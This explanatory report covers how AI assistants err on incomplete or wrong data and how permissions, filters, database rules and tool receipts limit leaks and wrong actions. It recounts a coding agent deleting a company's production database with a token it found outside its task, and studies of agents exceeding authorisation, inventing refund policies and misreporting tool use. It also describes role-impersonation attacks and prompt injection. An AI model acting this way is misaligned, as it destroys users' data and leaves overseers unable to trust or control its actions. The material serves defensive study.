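A correct query still gives a wrong answer if a relevant record is missing from the database. If the shop's €200 order had never reached the database, the assistant would report revenue of €120 for March instead of €320. Nothing in the database would show whether the order was missing or had never been placed.

In a knowledge graph, a missing fact can break the chain of relationships that leads to the answer. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed different facts from graphs while keeping the questions the same. Removing facts next to the answer harmed the results most, while removing facts around the entity named in the question often made no difference and sometimes improved them. The overall completeness of a graph is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular question can be answered reliably.

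*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) found that stronger language models alone did not make up for missing facts, and it warns that asking a model to fill the gaps may introduce fabricated evidence. The paper's system predicts the missing facts from patterns elsewhere in the graph, and it outperformed comparable methods on incomplete graphs. Its predictions are still guesses, so a program that pays invoices should not treat them as records.

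### Do models abstain when the data are insufficient?

If the data do not contain the answer, a careful system should abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the information given to a model as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The definition does not require the information to be true.

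Giving models retrieved text made them decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without the text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

Refusing every question with insufficient information would also block correct answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from training, and others could be guessed from a partial clue. Joren and colleagues instead decided when the model should abstain by combining its confidence with a label for whether the information was sufficient. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

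These models are now old, and a plain instruction may greatly reduce how often a model fills gaps in its reference material from its own knowledge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) asked two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps from its own knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, filled 90%. After one added sentence told them to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the figures fell to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% according to a stricter judge. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect is very large.

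Models may recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). Ordinary software can help by returning a fixed "no data" message whenever a query finds no rows, so the model does not write an answer. This safeguard does not work when the query finds some rows but not all the relevant ones.

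### Stale or wrong data

An instruction to abstain offers much less protection when the data are present but wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models questions with different sets of passages. One set did not contain the answer. In another, Setiawan had replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as a different singer's name.

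The models were told to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage had been altered to give a wrong answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the false information. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference. The instruction was to check whether the passages contained an answer, and the altered passage did contain one.

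Setiawan also tried having the models abstain when an answer conflicted with the one they would have given from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%. But the models answered only 33% of the questions for which they had good passages, down from 79%. The method would also do little for an organisation's own records, because the models have no memory of them to compare with.

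The models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and were tested on text instead of database rows. Larger models may detect more contradictions. But even a perfect model could not tell from one row that the row is out of date. If the shop has delivered a €50 order that the database still lists as cancelled, a correct query with the approved definition of revenue returns €320 instead of €370. To find the error, someone has to compare the record with another source, such as the courier's delivery data. Showing when the record last changed would at least give the user a reason to check.

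### An answer that departs from the data

The last point at which an error can occur is when the model turns the data into an answer. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) note in *KG-Guard* that a model given the relevant part of a graph may still answer from memory or misread the relationships. They restricted a model's answers to entities in the retrieved part of the graph, so it could not invent one. On three public test sets, between 46% and 63% of its responses were still wrong entities. These figures include cases in which the search had not retrieved the right entity, so they overstate how often the model departed from its data.

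Sawczyn and colleagues trained a small program to recognise the wrong entities from their position in the graph and their relation to the question. When the model tried again using the program's flags, the share of exactly correct answers rose by about 17 percentage points. This is far better than the result of the ontology checks, probably because the program learned from examples of the model's own mistakes. But it needs such examples, labelled right or wrong, for every new combination of model and search method.

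Smaller departures from the material are harder to detect. In Mohammadi's test, once the models had stopped filling gaps, most of the remaining errors made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". The stricter judge found an added or overstated claim in 17% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the parts that the material covered, and in 19% of Llama's. Mohammadi and the judges often disagreed about these cases, so the rates are rough.

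An inventory assistant could make the same mistake by turning "12 units at Monday's count" into "there are 12 units in stock". The number matches the database, so a program that compares only the figures would accept the sentence. A buyer who reads it on Friday may then order too little.

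## How well do access permissions prevent unauthorised access, and where must they be enforced?

An answer can match the data exactly and still reach someone who may not see it. Suppose an employee may read colleagues' names and departments but not their salaries, and asks an assistant for the average salary in each department. Developers can apply the permission in five places:

- **The instructions.** The developer adds the access policy to the model's input and tells the model to refuse questions that break it.
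- **The model itself.** Extra training, or an adjustment to the model's internal calculations while it runs, steers it towards what each role may know.
- **A second model.** Another language model screens the question, the query or the answer.
- **The search step.** Ordinary software leaves out restricted passages before any text reaches the model.
- **The database.** The database does not return the salary column to this employee, whatever query the model writes.

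Instructions, training and screening work only if a model judges each request correctly. Rules enforced in the search step and the database depend instead on accurate permissions and on correctly identifying who is asking.

### Asking a model to follow the policy

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply a policy given to them as text. The study used two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each database. One role could read everything, another only some tables, a third only selected columns, and the fourth very little. A request was forbidden if the role could not read all the data needed to answer it.

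The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a model read the policy and the question, then either wrote a query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and another checked the query against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned two small models on examples of correct queries and refusals. These models still received the policy as text, so an administrator could change the policy without retraining them.

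The main score combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of refusals that were justified. Recall, *R*, is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and is high only when both are high. The table gives F1 as a percentage, for models that saw no worked examples in their instructions.

| Model | Spider: one step | Spider: with checker | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one step | BIRD: with checker | BIRD: fine-tuned |
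|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 87.7 | – | 70.1 | 85.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 83.2 | 88.3 | – | 75.7 | 85.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 55.2 | 81.6 | 66.3 |

The checker improved every score. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of forbidden requests on its own and 86% with the checker. All four models had the same checker, GPT-4o-mini, which probably explains why their scores are so close. When Llama or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, about half of the refusals on Spider were for queries that the policy allowed.

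Fine-tuning produced the best score on Spider, but the researchers had trained the models only on Spider databases. The advantage disappeared on BIRD, which has more complex databases and longer policies.

In one failure, a user who could see names and departments asked for average salaries, and the single-step model wrote a query that read the salary column. Mistral sometimes output "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. In large databases, models also invented column names, such as "user_revenue" for "customer_income", and so failed to apply the policy that covered the data. A database would reject a query for a column that doesn't exist, so some of these wrongly permitted queries would disclose nothing.

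### Long policies

Klisura and colleagues also sorted the BIRD policies by length. The table gives the leakage rate, which they define as the percentage of queries that the system permitted although the policy forbade them.

| Average policy length | GPT-4o-mini, one step | GPT-4o-mini with checker | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
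| 22,700 characters | 19.2 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

The checker did best on short policies, but on long ones it did worse than the single-step model, which had examples in its instructions. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper reports that, on long policies, the system with the checker refused 97% of forbidden requests but had a leakage rate of 33%. These figures conflict if they describe the same requests.

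The policies in this test are GRANT statements, the commands administrators use to set permissions in SQL databases. The database software can enforce these statements itself. An ordinary program produced the test's answer key by comparing each role's permissions with the tables and columns needed. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still be estimating a decision that software can make exactly.

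A model's judgement may be more useful where nobody has written the rule in a form software can apply, but the available results are not encouraging. Klisura and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of organisational roles and asked whether each request deserved full access, partial access or rejection. On the hardest requests, the average F1 across the three answers was 20% when the model answered in one step and 25% with a checking step.

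### Filtering with language models

Many documents mix information that a reader may see with information that they may not, and sorting them by hand is expensive. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that screens requests using plain-language descriptions of roles. A filter first judges whether someone in the user's role could properly ask the question. The system then adds the role to the search, writes an answer, compares the answer with the retrieved text and screens it again. The same language model does the filtering and the answering.

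The researchers based their test data on the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each type of character can cast only certain spells. They collected 603 spell descriptions and wrote 389 questions with help from GPT-4o. The system was supposed to block 261 of the questions, such as a paladin's question about a wizard's spell, and answer the other 128.

With its best model, Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER made the right decision on 85% of the questions and had an F1 score of 89%. These figures don't distinguish leaks from needless refusals, but both can be estimated from the published precision and recall. Recall was 91%, so the system blocked about 237 of the 261 forbidden questions and let about 24 through. Precision was 87%, so those 237 made up 87% of all refusals, and the system also refused about 35 permitted questions.

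The next table gives the same estimates for other filters. The static filter is ordinary software that compares the user's role with the labels on each spell and passes only matching descriptions to the model. The last row describes an imaginary system that refuses every question.

| System | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Forbidden questions answered, of 261 | Permitted questions refused, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
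| ARBITER with Qwen2.5-14B | 85 | 89 | 24 | 35 |
| ARBITER with Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 83 | 18 | 81 |
| Static filter with Qwen2.5-14B | 91 | 93 | 5 | 32 |
| Refuse everything | 67 | 80 | 0 | 128 |

A system that answers nothing would have an F1 score of 80%, so a score of 89% is less impressive than it sounds. ARBITER and the static filter differ by six points in accuracy but by much more in leaks, about 24 compared with five.

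For confidential files, the 9% of forbidden requests that got through matters most. Suppose staff make 10,000 requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden. At the rates in the test, the system would answer nine forbidden requests a day and refuse about 2,700 legitimate ones. Someone who wanted a particular file could also rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent user can learn from each refusal.

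The static filter's few leaks came instead from the model's memory. The spells are public, so the model could describe them even when the filter had withheld the description. It could not do this with a company's private files unless someone had trained it on them. Many of the filter's wrong refusals happened because the search missed a relevant spell, not because of the permission.

Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap may be unacceptable for classified or highly regulated data. ARBITER is easier to justify as an extra check on text that has already passed an enforced filter, because any leak it catches is one the filter missed. Even then, its needless refusals would be a considerable drawback.

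### Adjusting the model's internal calculations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations for one question form separate clusters depending on the role attached to it. The paper's method uses these clusters to steer the model's answers without retraining it.

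The developer first runs sample questions for each department and averages the resulting activations. Each average is an "anchor" for that department. When a user asks a question, software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for the user's own department. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software moves the activations *h* towards the user's own anchor *c* and away from the anchors *c*ⱼ of departments that the user may not access:

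$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. If an activation were a single number, 2, with the permitted anchor at 4 and one forbidden anchor at 0, the new value would be 2 + 1.2 + 0.04 = 3.24. In a real model, the same calculation applies to thousands of numbers at several layers.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11,000 invented questions about five departments. With the access rules written in the instructions, restricted terms appeared in answers at a rate of 1.8% to 3.3%. Steering reduced the rate to between 0.5% and 0.9%. The measure counts terms associated with other departments, so it could miss a leak that uses other words.

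The researchers also tried prompts in which a user pretended to have another role. These got past the restrictions about 90% of the time when the model had no access rules, 29% with rules written in its instructions and 9% with steering. The reduction of about 90% that the paper emphasises compares steering with no rules. Steering prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded against written rules. It made answers 10% to 25% slower than with no rules.

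This is a real improvement, but about one attack in eleven still worked. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may have trouble when departments legitimately share information. They also tested only single questions, so a user might still be able to collect restricted facts over a longer conversation. The developer needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that offer models only over the internet do not normally provide. *Permit* (2026) similarly changes a model's internal representations according to permissions.

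### Filtering before the model reads anything

Like the every-participant rule, a filter at this stage relies on the model being unable to reveal a document it never received. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that checks the user's role and their relationship to the record but not the wording of the request, so a persuasive or misleading prompt cannot change its decision.

This assurance has a precise form. Suppose two document stores, *D* and *D′*, contain the same documents that a user may read but different restricted ones. If the filter works and the model was not trained on the restricted documents, then for any question *q* from that user,

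$$P(\text{answer} \mid q, D) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, D')$$

The answer cannot reveal anything about the restricted documents, because it would have been equally likely whatever they contained. No refusal rate guarantees this, since a model that refused all of 1,000 forbidden requests might still answer the next one if it is worded differently.

Where the software applies the filter also matters. Using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements:

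- Each passage carries a label showing who may read it, and the search considers only passages that match the user. A change in permissions then requires an update to every affected passage.
- The search returns everything relevant, and software removes restricted passages before the model sees them. This is the easiest arrangement to build and the weakest, because nothing else protects the passage if the removal fails.
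- Each group has a separate store. This gives strong isolation but duplicates documents that several groups share, and it makes questions across stores harder to answer.

Removing passages after the search can also reveal that restricted documents exist, even when the removal works correctly. If the search fetches the ten closest passages and software removes seven, the user gets an answer based on only three, even if the store holds other useful passages they are allowed to read. The user may infer from an unusually thin answer that passages were removed. Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend applying permissions before the search wherever possible, so that documents the user is not allowed to read don't affect the results.

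### Letting the database apply the rule

Databases can restrict columns as well as rows. In an example from Oracle's *Column Level Security*, a user may read the name and ID columns of an employee table but not the email column. The user gets only the permitted columns when reading the table, and an error when asking for email addresses directly.

For structured data, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) requires software to check whether the user may access the person or thing in the question, the area of the business that holds the data, and each field in the answer. The software should make these checks before running the query and, if a name is ambiguous, before offering the user a choice of matches. Otherwise, when a hospital clerk asks about Anna Keller, the assistant might reply, "Do you mean the Anna Keller in oncology or the one in maternity?" and reveal which departments are treating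 two patients before any query has run.

Few tests have measured how well databases enforce permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protection methods, cites one in which row-level security reduced leakage between organisations sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a drop from two leaks to none, which could be due to chance. The case for enforcing permissions in the database rests much more on how it works, since it leaves out restricted rows every time if it has the right policy and the correct user identity.

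Neither condition holds by default. A shared account hides the user's identity from the database, and search services can have the same problem. Amazon Web Services' *Document-level access controls* warns developers that the permission filter in its Bedrock service is not a security boundary. Bedrock filters results for whichever user the application names, but it cannot verify that this is the person asking. If a faulty application names the finance director when a trainee is asking, the filter will return documents the director is allowed to see.

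Permissions can also be out of date. Many search systems copy each document's access list when they index it. If an employee leaves the legal team on Monday and the next update is on Sunday, the index may still treat them as a member for six days. AWS says that Amazon Quick copies the access lists for Google Drive documents each time it scans the drive, then verifies the user's permissions again when they ask a question. This reduces the delay but does not help if the original list is wrong, such as when someone has shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company.

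### Restricted facts that permitted answers reveal

A user may be able to work out a restricted fact from answers they are allowed to see. Suppose a manager can see each department's total monthly pay but not individual salaries. One department's total is €42,000 in March and €46,500 in April, after one person has joined. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new employee earns €4,500 a month.

Both requests comply with the policy, so a filter that checks them one at a time will allow them. A rule against totals for fewer than five people would not block them either, because the groups contain ten and eleven. The system would have to account for what the user already knows, including facts learned elsewhere. People could always make such comparisons, but an assistant that can run dozens of queries makes them much quicker.

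Few studies of defences address effects that build up over many queries or spread to unknown future ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 31 examine such effects, compared with only two of the 56 mainly about defences. The survey gives no overall ranking of the methods because studies report leakage in units that cannot be compared.

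Access permissions also leave a gap for prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking the user's identity before the search does not block instructions planted in a document the user is allowed to read. The user's own files therefore remain exposed to attacks like EchoLeak.

### Leaks across the links of a knowledge graph

Two search stages that each seem secure can still leak data when a developer connects them. Some systems first search for relevant passages, then use a knowledge graph to find related ones. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) tested such systems that checked permissions during the first stage but not the second.

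Suppose an engineer asks about a login service. The search returns only engineering documents that the engineer may read, and one of them mentions a supplier called CloudCorp. The graph links CloudCorp to every document that mentions it, including another company's confidential report on a security incident. The software follows the links from the permitted document to CloudCorp and then to the report, and adds the report to the model's input. This leak takes two hops, where a hop is one step along a link.

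Thornton used three collections. One contained 1,000 generated documents belonging to four imaginary organisations. Another contained 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with its departments treated as separate groups. The third contained sections of annual reports by 20 US companies, grouped by industry. The emails and reports are public, so Thornton assigned them access restrictions for the experiment. The table covers ordinary questions, with no attacker involved.

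| Collection | Questions that brought in restricted items | Restricted items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Generated company documents | 334 of 350 (95%) | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 139 of 200 (70%) | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 0.4 |

The first-stage search alone brought in no restricted items from any collection. All the leaks came from the graph, and every one took exactly two hops. Many of the connections had little meaning because the software that built the graph had treated dates, sums of money and general terms as entities. Two unrelated documents could be linked because they mentioned the same date. When Thornton rebuilt the generated collection without deliberately shared names, 93 of 100 questions designed to cross the boundaries still brought in restricted items.

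These figures measure what entered the model's input, and much less reached the answers. For Enron questions with leaks, Thornton's score for restricted names in the answer (from 0 to 1) was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores for restricted facts were below 0.01. These scores depend on what the models happened to include, and a question aimed at the restricted material could reveal more.

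The remedy is to check permissions again for everything the graph search reaches. For an item *v* and a user *u*, the software requires

$$\text{group}(v) = \text{group}(u) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{sensitivity}(v) \le \text{clearance}(u)$$

With this check, the number of restricted items fell to zero in all three collections, and the search took no longer. The result had to be zero by design, because the check removes exactly the items that Thornton counts as leaks. The more informative results are how much leaked without the check and how much useful material the check removed.

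In the generated collection, the number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56. Shared entities such as CloudCorp belong to no group, so they fail the check and the software discards them all, including those that would have helped the engineer. Thornton suggests recording which groups mention each entity, letting the search pass through entities that the user's group mentions, and applying the full check to the documents it reaches. The paper does not test this version.

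The check also relies on correct labels. Thornton changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random and still measured no leaks, but the labels showing which group owned each document remained correct. A confidential report filed under the wrong organisation would still pass the check. Limiting the search to one hop is simpler and also stopped the leaks. However, it might not stop them in a graph that links documents directly, and it prevents the search from finding related documents through shared entities.

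The links in a graph may be sensitive even without the documents, as when one connects an employee to a disciplinary investigation. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract entities and their relationships. Permissions therefore need to cover the links as well as the text.

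### After the model has read the data

Read permissions control what enters the model's input, but they do not automatically apply to what the model writes. Palantir's *AIP Logic* describes this limit in the software company's tool for building functions that combine language models with an organisation's data. The tool's row and column controls prevent the model from reading data that the user is not allowed to see, but they do not cover the model's output or the changes it drafts to the organisation's records.

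Suppose the head of human resources asks an agent to summarise a disciplinary case and save the summary on a project page that forty people can open. The head may read the case, so the agent may read it too. If the agent may also write to the page, each step follows the rules, but all forty people can read the summary because the page's permissions apply to it.

Palantir's *Access control propagation* explains that rows become ordinary data once a user has received them, with no tag that later software could use to reapply the access rule. The same applies to exported files, data in application logs and results passed between functions. A developer reading the logs to find a fault may see passages from files that they could not open directly.

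Access permissions must also cover stored conversations. If an assistant saves an answer it gave to the finance director and reuses it for a trainee, the filter on the original files never runs. Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting an assistant's memory by user, organisation, task and time, and making sensitive entries expire.

Palantir offers a second type of control, called a marking. A table built from a marked table inherits the marking, and nobody without permission for that marking can open either table. Palantir advises customers to use row filters and markings together when they need to protect both the original data and anything derived from it. In the disciplinary case, a marking on the summary would keep out most of the forty people.

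Markings can also restrict harmless results. A company-wide headcount calculated from a marked staff table would inherit the marking, although it reveals nothing about any individual. Someone authorised to remove the marking would have to decide whether the headcount is safe to share, and assess other reports built from the same table separately.

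## Can permissions stop a wrong action, or only limit its damage?

Software enforces a permission to act in much the same way as a permission to read. When an agent requests a refund, a program outside the model compares the request with a rule, such as "this agent may refund orders", and pays if the request fits. The rule doesn't cover why the agent made the request, so if the agent bases a refund on a returns policy it made up, the request still fits and the shop loses the money.

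A permission therefore stops a wrong action only when the false belief leads the agent to try something it is not allowed to do. Otherwise, it can at most limit the damage.

### A refund under an invented policy

A shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. On day 45, a customer asks for her money back on a €200 coat. The agent looks up the order but not the returns policy, writes that the shop has a 60-day goodwill period, and requests a refund of €200. No such period exists, but the agent has permission to issue refunds, so the payment goes through.

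*The Agent Knew* (2026) found that, in a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents using leading models sometimes made up an authorisation before taking a forbidden action.

Suppose the shop now caps refunds at €50. The software rejects the €200 payment, but only because of its size. The agent could still refund €50 under the same invented policy, and could do so four times unless the cap covers the total for each order. A customer returning a €40 scarf on day 45 would get a full refund.

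Next, the shop changes the refund tool so that it looks up the order before paying. The tool rejects a request if the order does not exist, belongs to another customer or has already been refunded, or if the amount is more than the customer paid. These checks stop many fabrications, but the coat refund still passes because the order is real and the amount is right. To block it, the shop must also code the 30-day limit into the tool, which then compares the delivery date with today's date. The shop can add a similar check for any condition that its records can confirm or rule out. The records do not show whether the coat arrived torn, so a refund based on an invented report of damage would still go through.

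Finally, a member of staff has to approve each refund. An experienced employee who reads "€200, within goodwill period" would know that the shop has no such period, but a new employee might approve the refund. If the screen also shows the delivery date and the real policy, either could spot the problem.

| What is wrong | Permission to refund | Cap of €50 per order | Order lookup | Human approval |
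|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order number is invented | Passes | Loses at most €50 | Stops it | May stop it |
| The amount exceeds the price paid | Passes | Loses at most €50 | Stops it | May stop it |
| The returns period is invented | Passes | Loses at most €50 | Passes, unless the code includes the 30-day limit | Depends on whether the reviewer knows or sees the policy |
| The report of damage is invented | Passes | Loses at most €50 | Passes | Depends on whether the reviewer reads the customer's message |

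### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found a login credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The volume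 the agent deleted contained the production data, the live records customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

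When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Models write such explanations after the event, so this one may not describe what led to the deletion. But the guess would explain why an agent working on staging deleted live data.

The agent made a false assumption about which data the volume held. It also had excessive permission, because a file it could read contained a token that worked across the whole account. If the token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused the request even if the agent had made the same guess. If the agent had had the broad token but been right about the volume, it would probably have left the volume alone, but the token would still have been available for some other mistake.

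A narrower permission could have prevented this wrong action, because the guess took the agent outside its task. It would not have helped if the agent had been allowed to delete staging volumes and had picked the wrong one.

PocketOS had also given the agent a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent quoted the rule in its explanation, but no software enforced it.

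Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could restrict tokens. Crane writes that customers could not limit them by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already restrict a token to a single project or environment, but the steps for creating one didn't make this option clear. As Abdelwahab describes them, these restrictions control where a token works but not what its holder can do there. Least privilege requires both limits, because a token restricted to production and meant for managing domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

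### Making mistakes cheaper

Several other measures would have helped PocketOS, whatever the agent believed. One is to use separate credentials for reading and writing. An agent investigating a fault needs to see settings and logs, which it can do with a read-only credential. Software issues a write credential only for the step that needs it and withdraws it afterwards. The separation fails if the agent can find a more powerful token in a nearby file, so the organisation also has to keep its other credentials where the agent can't access them.

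A dry run shows what a change would do without making it. Railway's "staged changes" feature lists proposed changes, which take effect only when the user deploys them. A list showing the removal of a production volume would have given PocketOS a chance to stop it, if someone had read the list and known what the volume was for.

Organisations can also make actions reversible. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the interface for programs carried them out immediately. After the incident, the company added the same delay there, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The delay protects against wrong actions caused by false beliefs or excessive permissions, as long as someone notices within two days. It is less useful for an email that someone has already read, or for a refund that a dishonest customer has withdrawn from the bank.

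### How often agents exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond what a user has asked them to do. They developed 44 real cases into 286 test tasks and ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

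For each task, the researchers listed in advance one or more actions that the user's request did not authorise. A run counted as a breach if the agent took any of them, whether or not the action caused harm. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but the run is still a breach because the agent also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

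Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, to test whether agents would respect a boundary expressed in ordinary language. They did not test enforced limits, so the 19.2% measures how often permissions might be needed but not how well they work. A read-only forum account would have prevented the post. But a permission is hard to write when the same action, such as deleting an email, is right in one task and wrong in the next.

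| Condition | Runs with a breach (%) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2 |
| Best combination of model, effort and harness | 10.5 |
| Worst combination | 26.6 |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3 |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1 |
| Matched tasks, ordinary pressure | 23.5 |
| Matched tasks, malicious instructions planted | 17.6 |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0 |
| Agent did not | 21.6 |

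More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures than when an attacker had planted instructions. Breaches were about as common when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%).

The tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. But the count omits any unauthorised action the researchers had not listed. The study also does not separate breaches based on a fabrication from those in which the agent had the facts right but did more than the user wanted.

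Agents may overstep even after reading the relevant rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for patients. The agents broke a permission rule, such as the requirement to get the patient's permission before scheduling care, in 29% of the runs in which they had read the guidance on consent and 39% of the runs in which they had not.

Whether an agent gathers enough evidence before acting seems to matter a good deal. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) examined 6,246 runs of company agents. In more than 99% of them the agent looked something up before acting, but in about a third of the cases where the action was unauthorised, it did harm before it had enough evidence to decide. When agents did gather enough evidence first, the four strongest configurations decided correctly in 97% to 100% of such cases, and the weakest models in only 55% to 60%. The agents that checked first may have been more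 careful in general. Still, a developer can require every agent to check first, for example by making a refund tool reject any request until the agent has fetched the returns policy.

### Proof that a tool ran

To enforce that order, the software needs evidence that the lookup took place, and the agent's word is not enough. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the software running the tools should issue a signed receipt for every call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, the number of results and important facts from the output. It also contains a hash of the input and another of the output, each a short code that changes if the data change. The software then computes a signature with a secret key *k*:

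$$s = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{receipt number, tool, input hash, output hash, time})$$

HMAC is a standard method for making a code that only someone with the key can produce. The model never receives the key, so it cannot forge a receipt. In its answer, the model labels each claim with the receipt that supports it, and the software compares the two. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

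Basu tested the method on 1,800 agent answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an error that the test's design had inserted.

| Inserted error | Caught (%) |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2 |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3 |
| A wrong fact | 89.1 |
| A wrong count | 87.6 |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3 |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4 |

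The checks took about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average only about 87%, so the overall figure is hard to reconcile with them.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where two-thirds of the answers were wrong. If 20 answers in 1,000 contained an error, a system with the published overall rates would catch about 18 and also flag about 39 correct answers. Real fabrications may also be harder to catch than inserted ones.

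Receipts show that a call happened and what it returned, but not whether the data were right or the agent drew the right conclusion. In the refund case, a missing receipt would reveal that the agent had never opened the returns policy. If the agent had opened the policy and misread "30 days" as "60 days", comparing its number with the receipt could catch the error. But if it had read the policy correctly and wrongly decided that the customer deserved an exception, the receipts would not reveal the mistake.

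The comparison also has to happen outside the model. *The Agent Knew* gave models a true log of their own activity before they reported on it, but this reduced the rate of one kind of false report only from 80% to 71%. A later design, *Epistemic Guard* (2026), provides no way to sign the model's own text, so an agent cannot pass that text off as a tool's output.

Signing tool calls is not yet standard. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four AI vendors, Anthropic and Google, offered it. The signatures show which model issued a call and that nobody altered it, but not whether the model's answer matches what the tool returned.

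### What reviewers catch

People who approve an agent's actions often miss even obvious dangers. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. At one point the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

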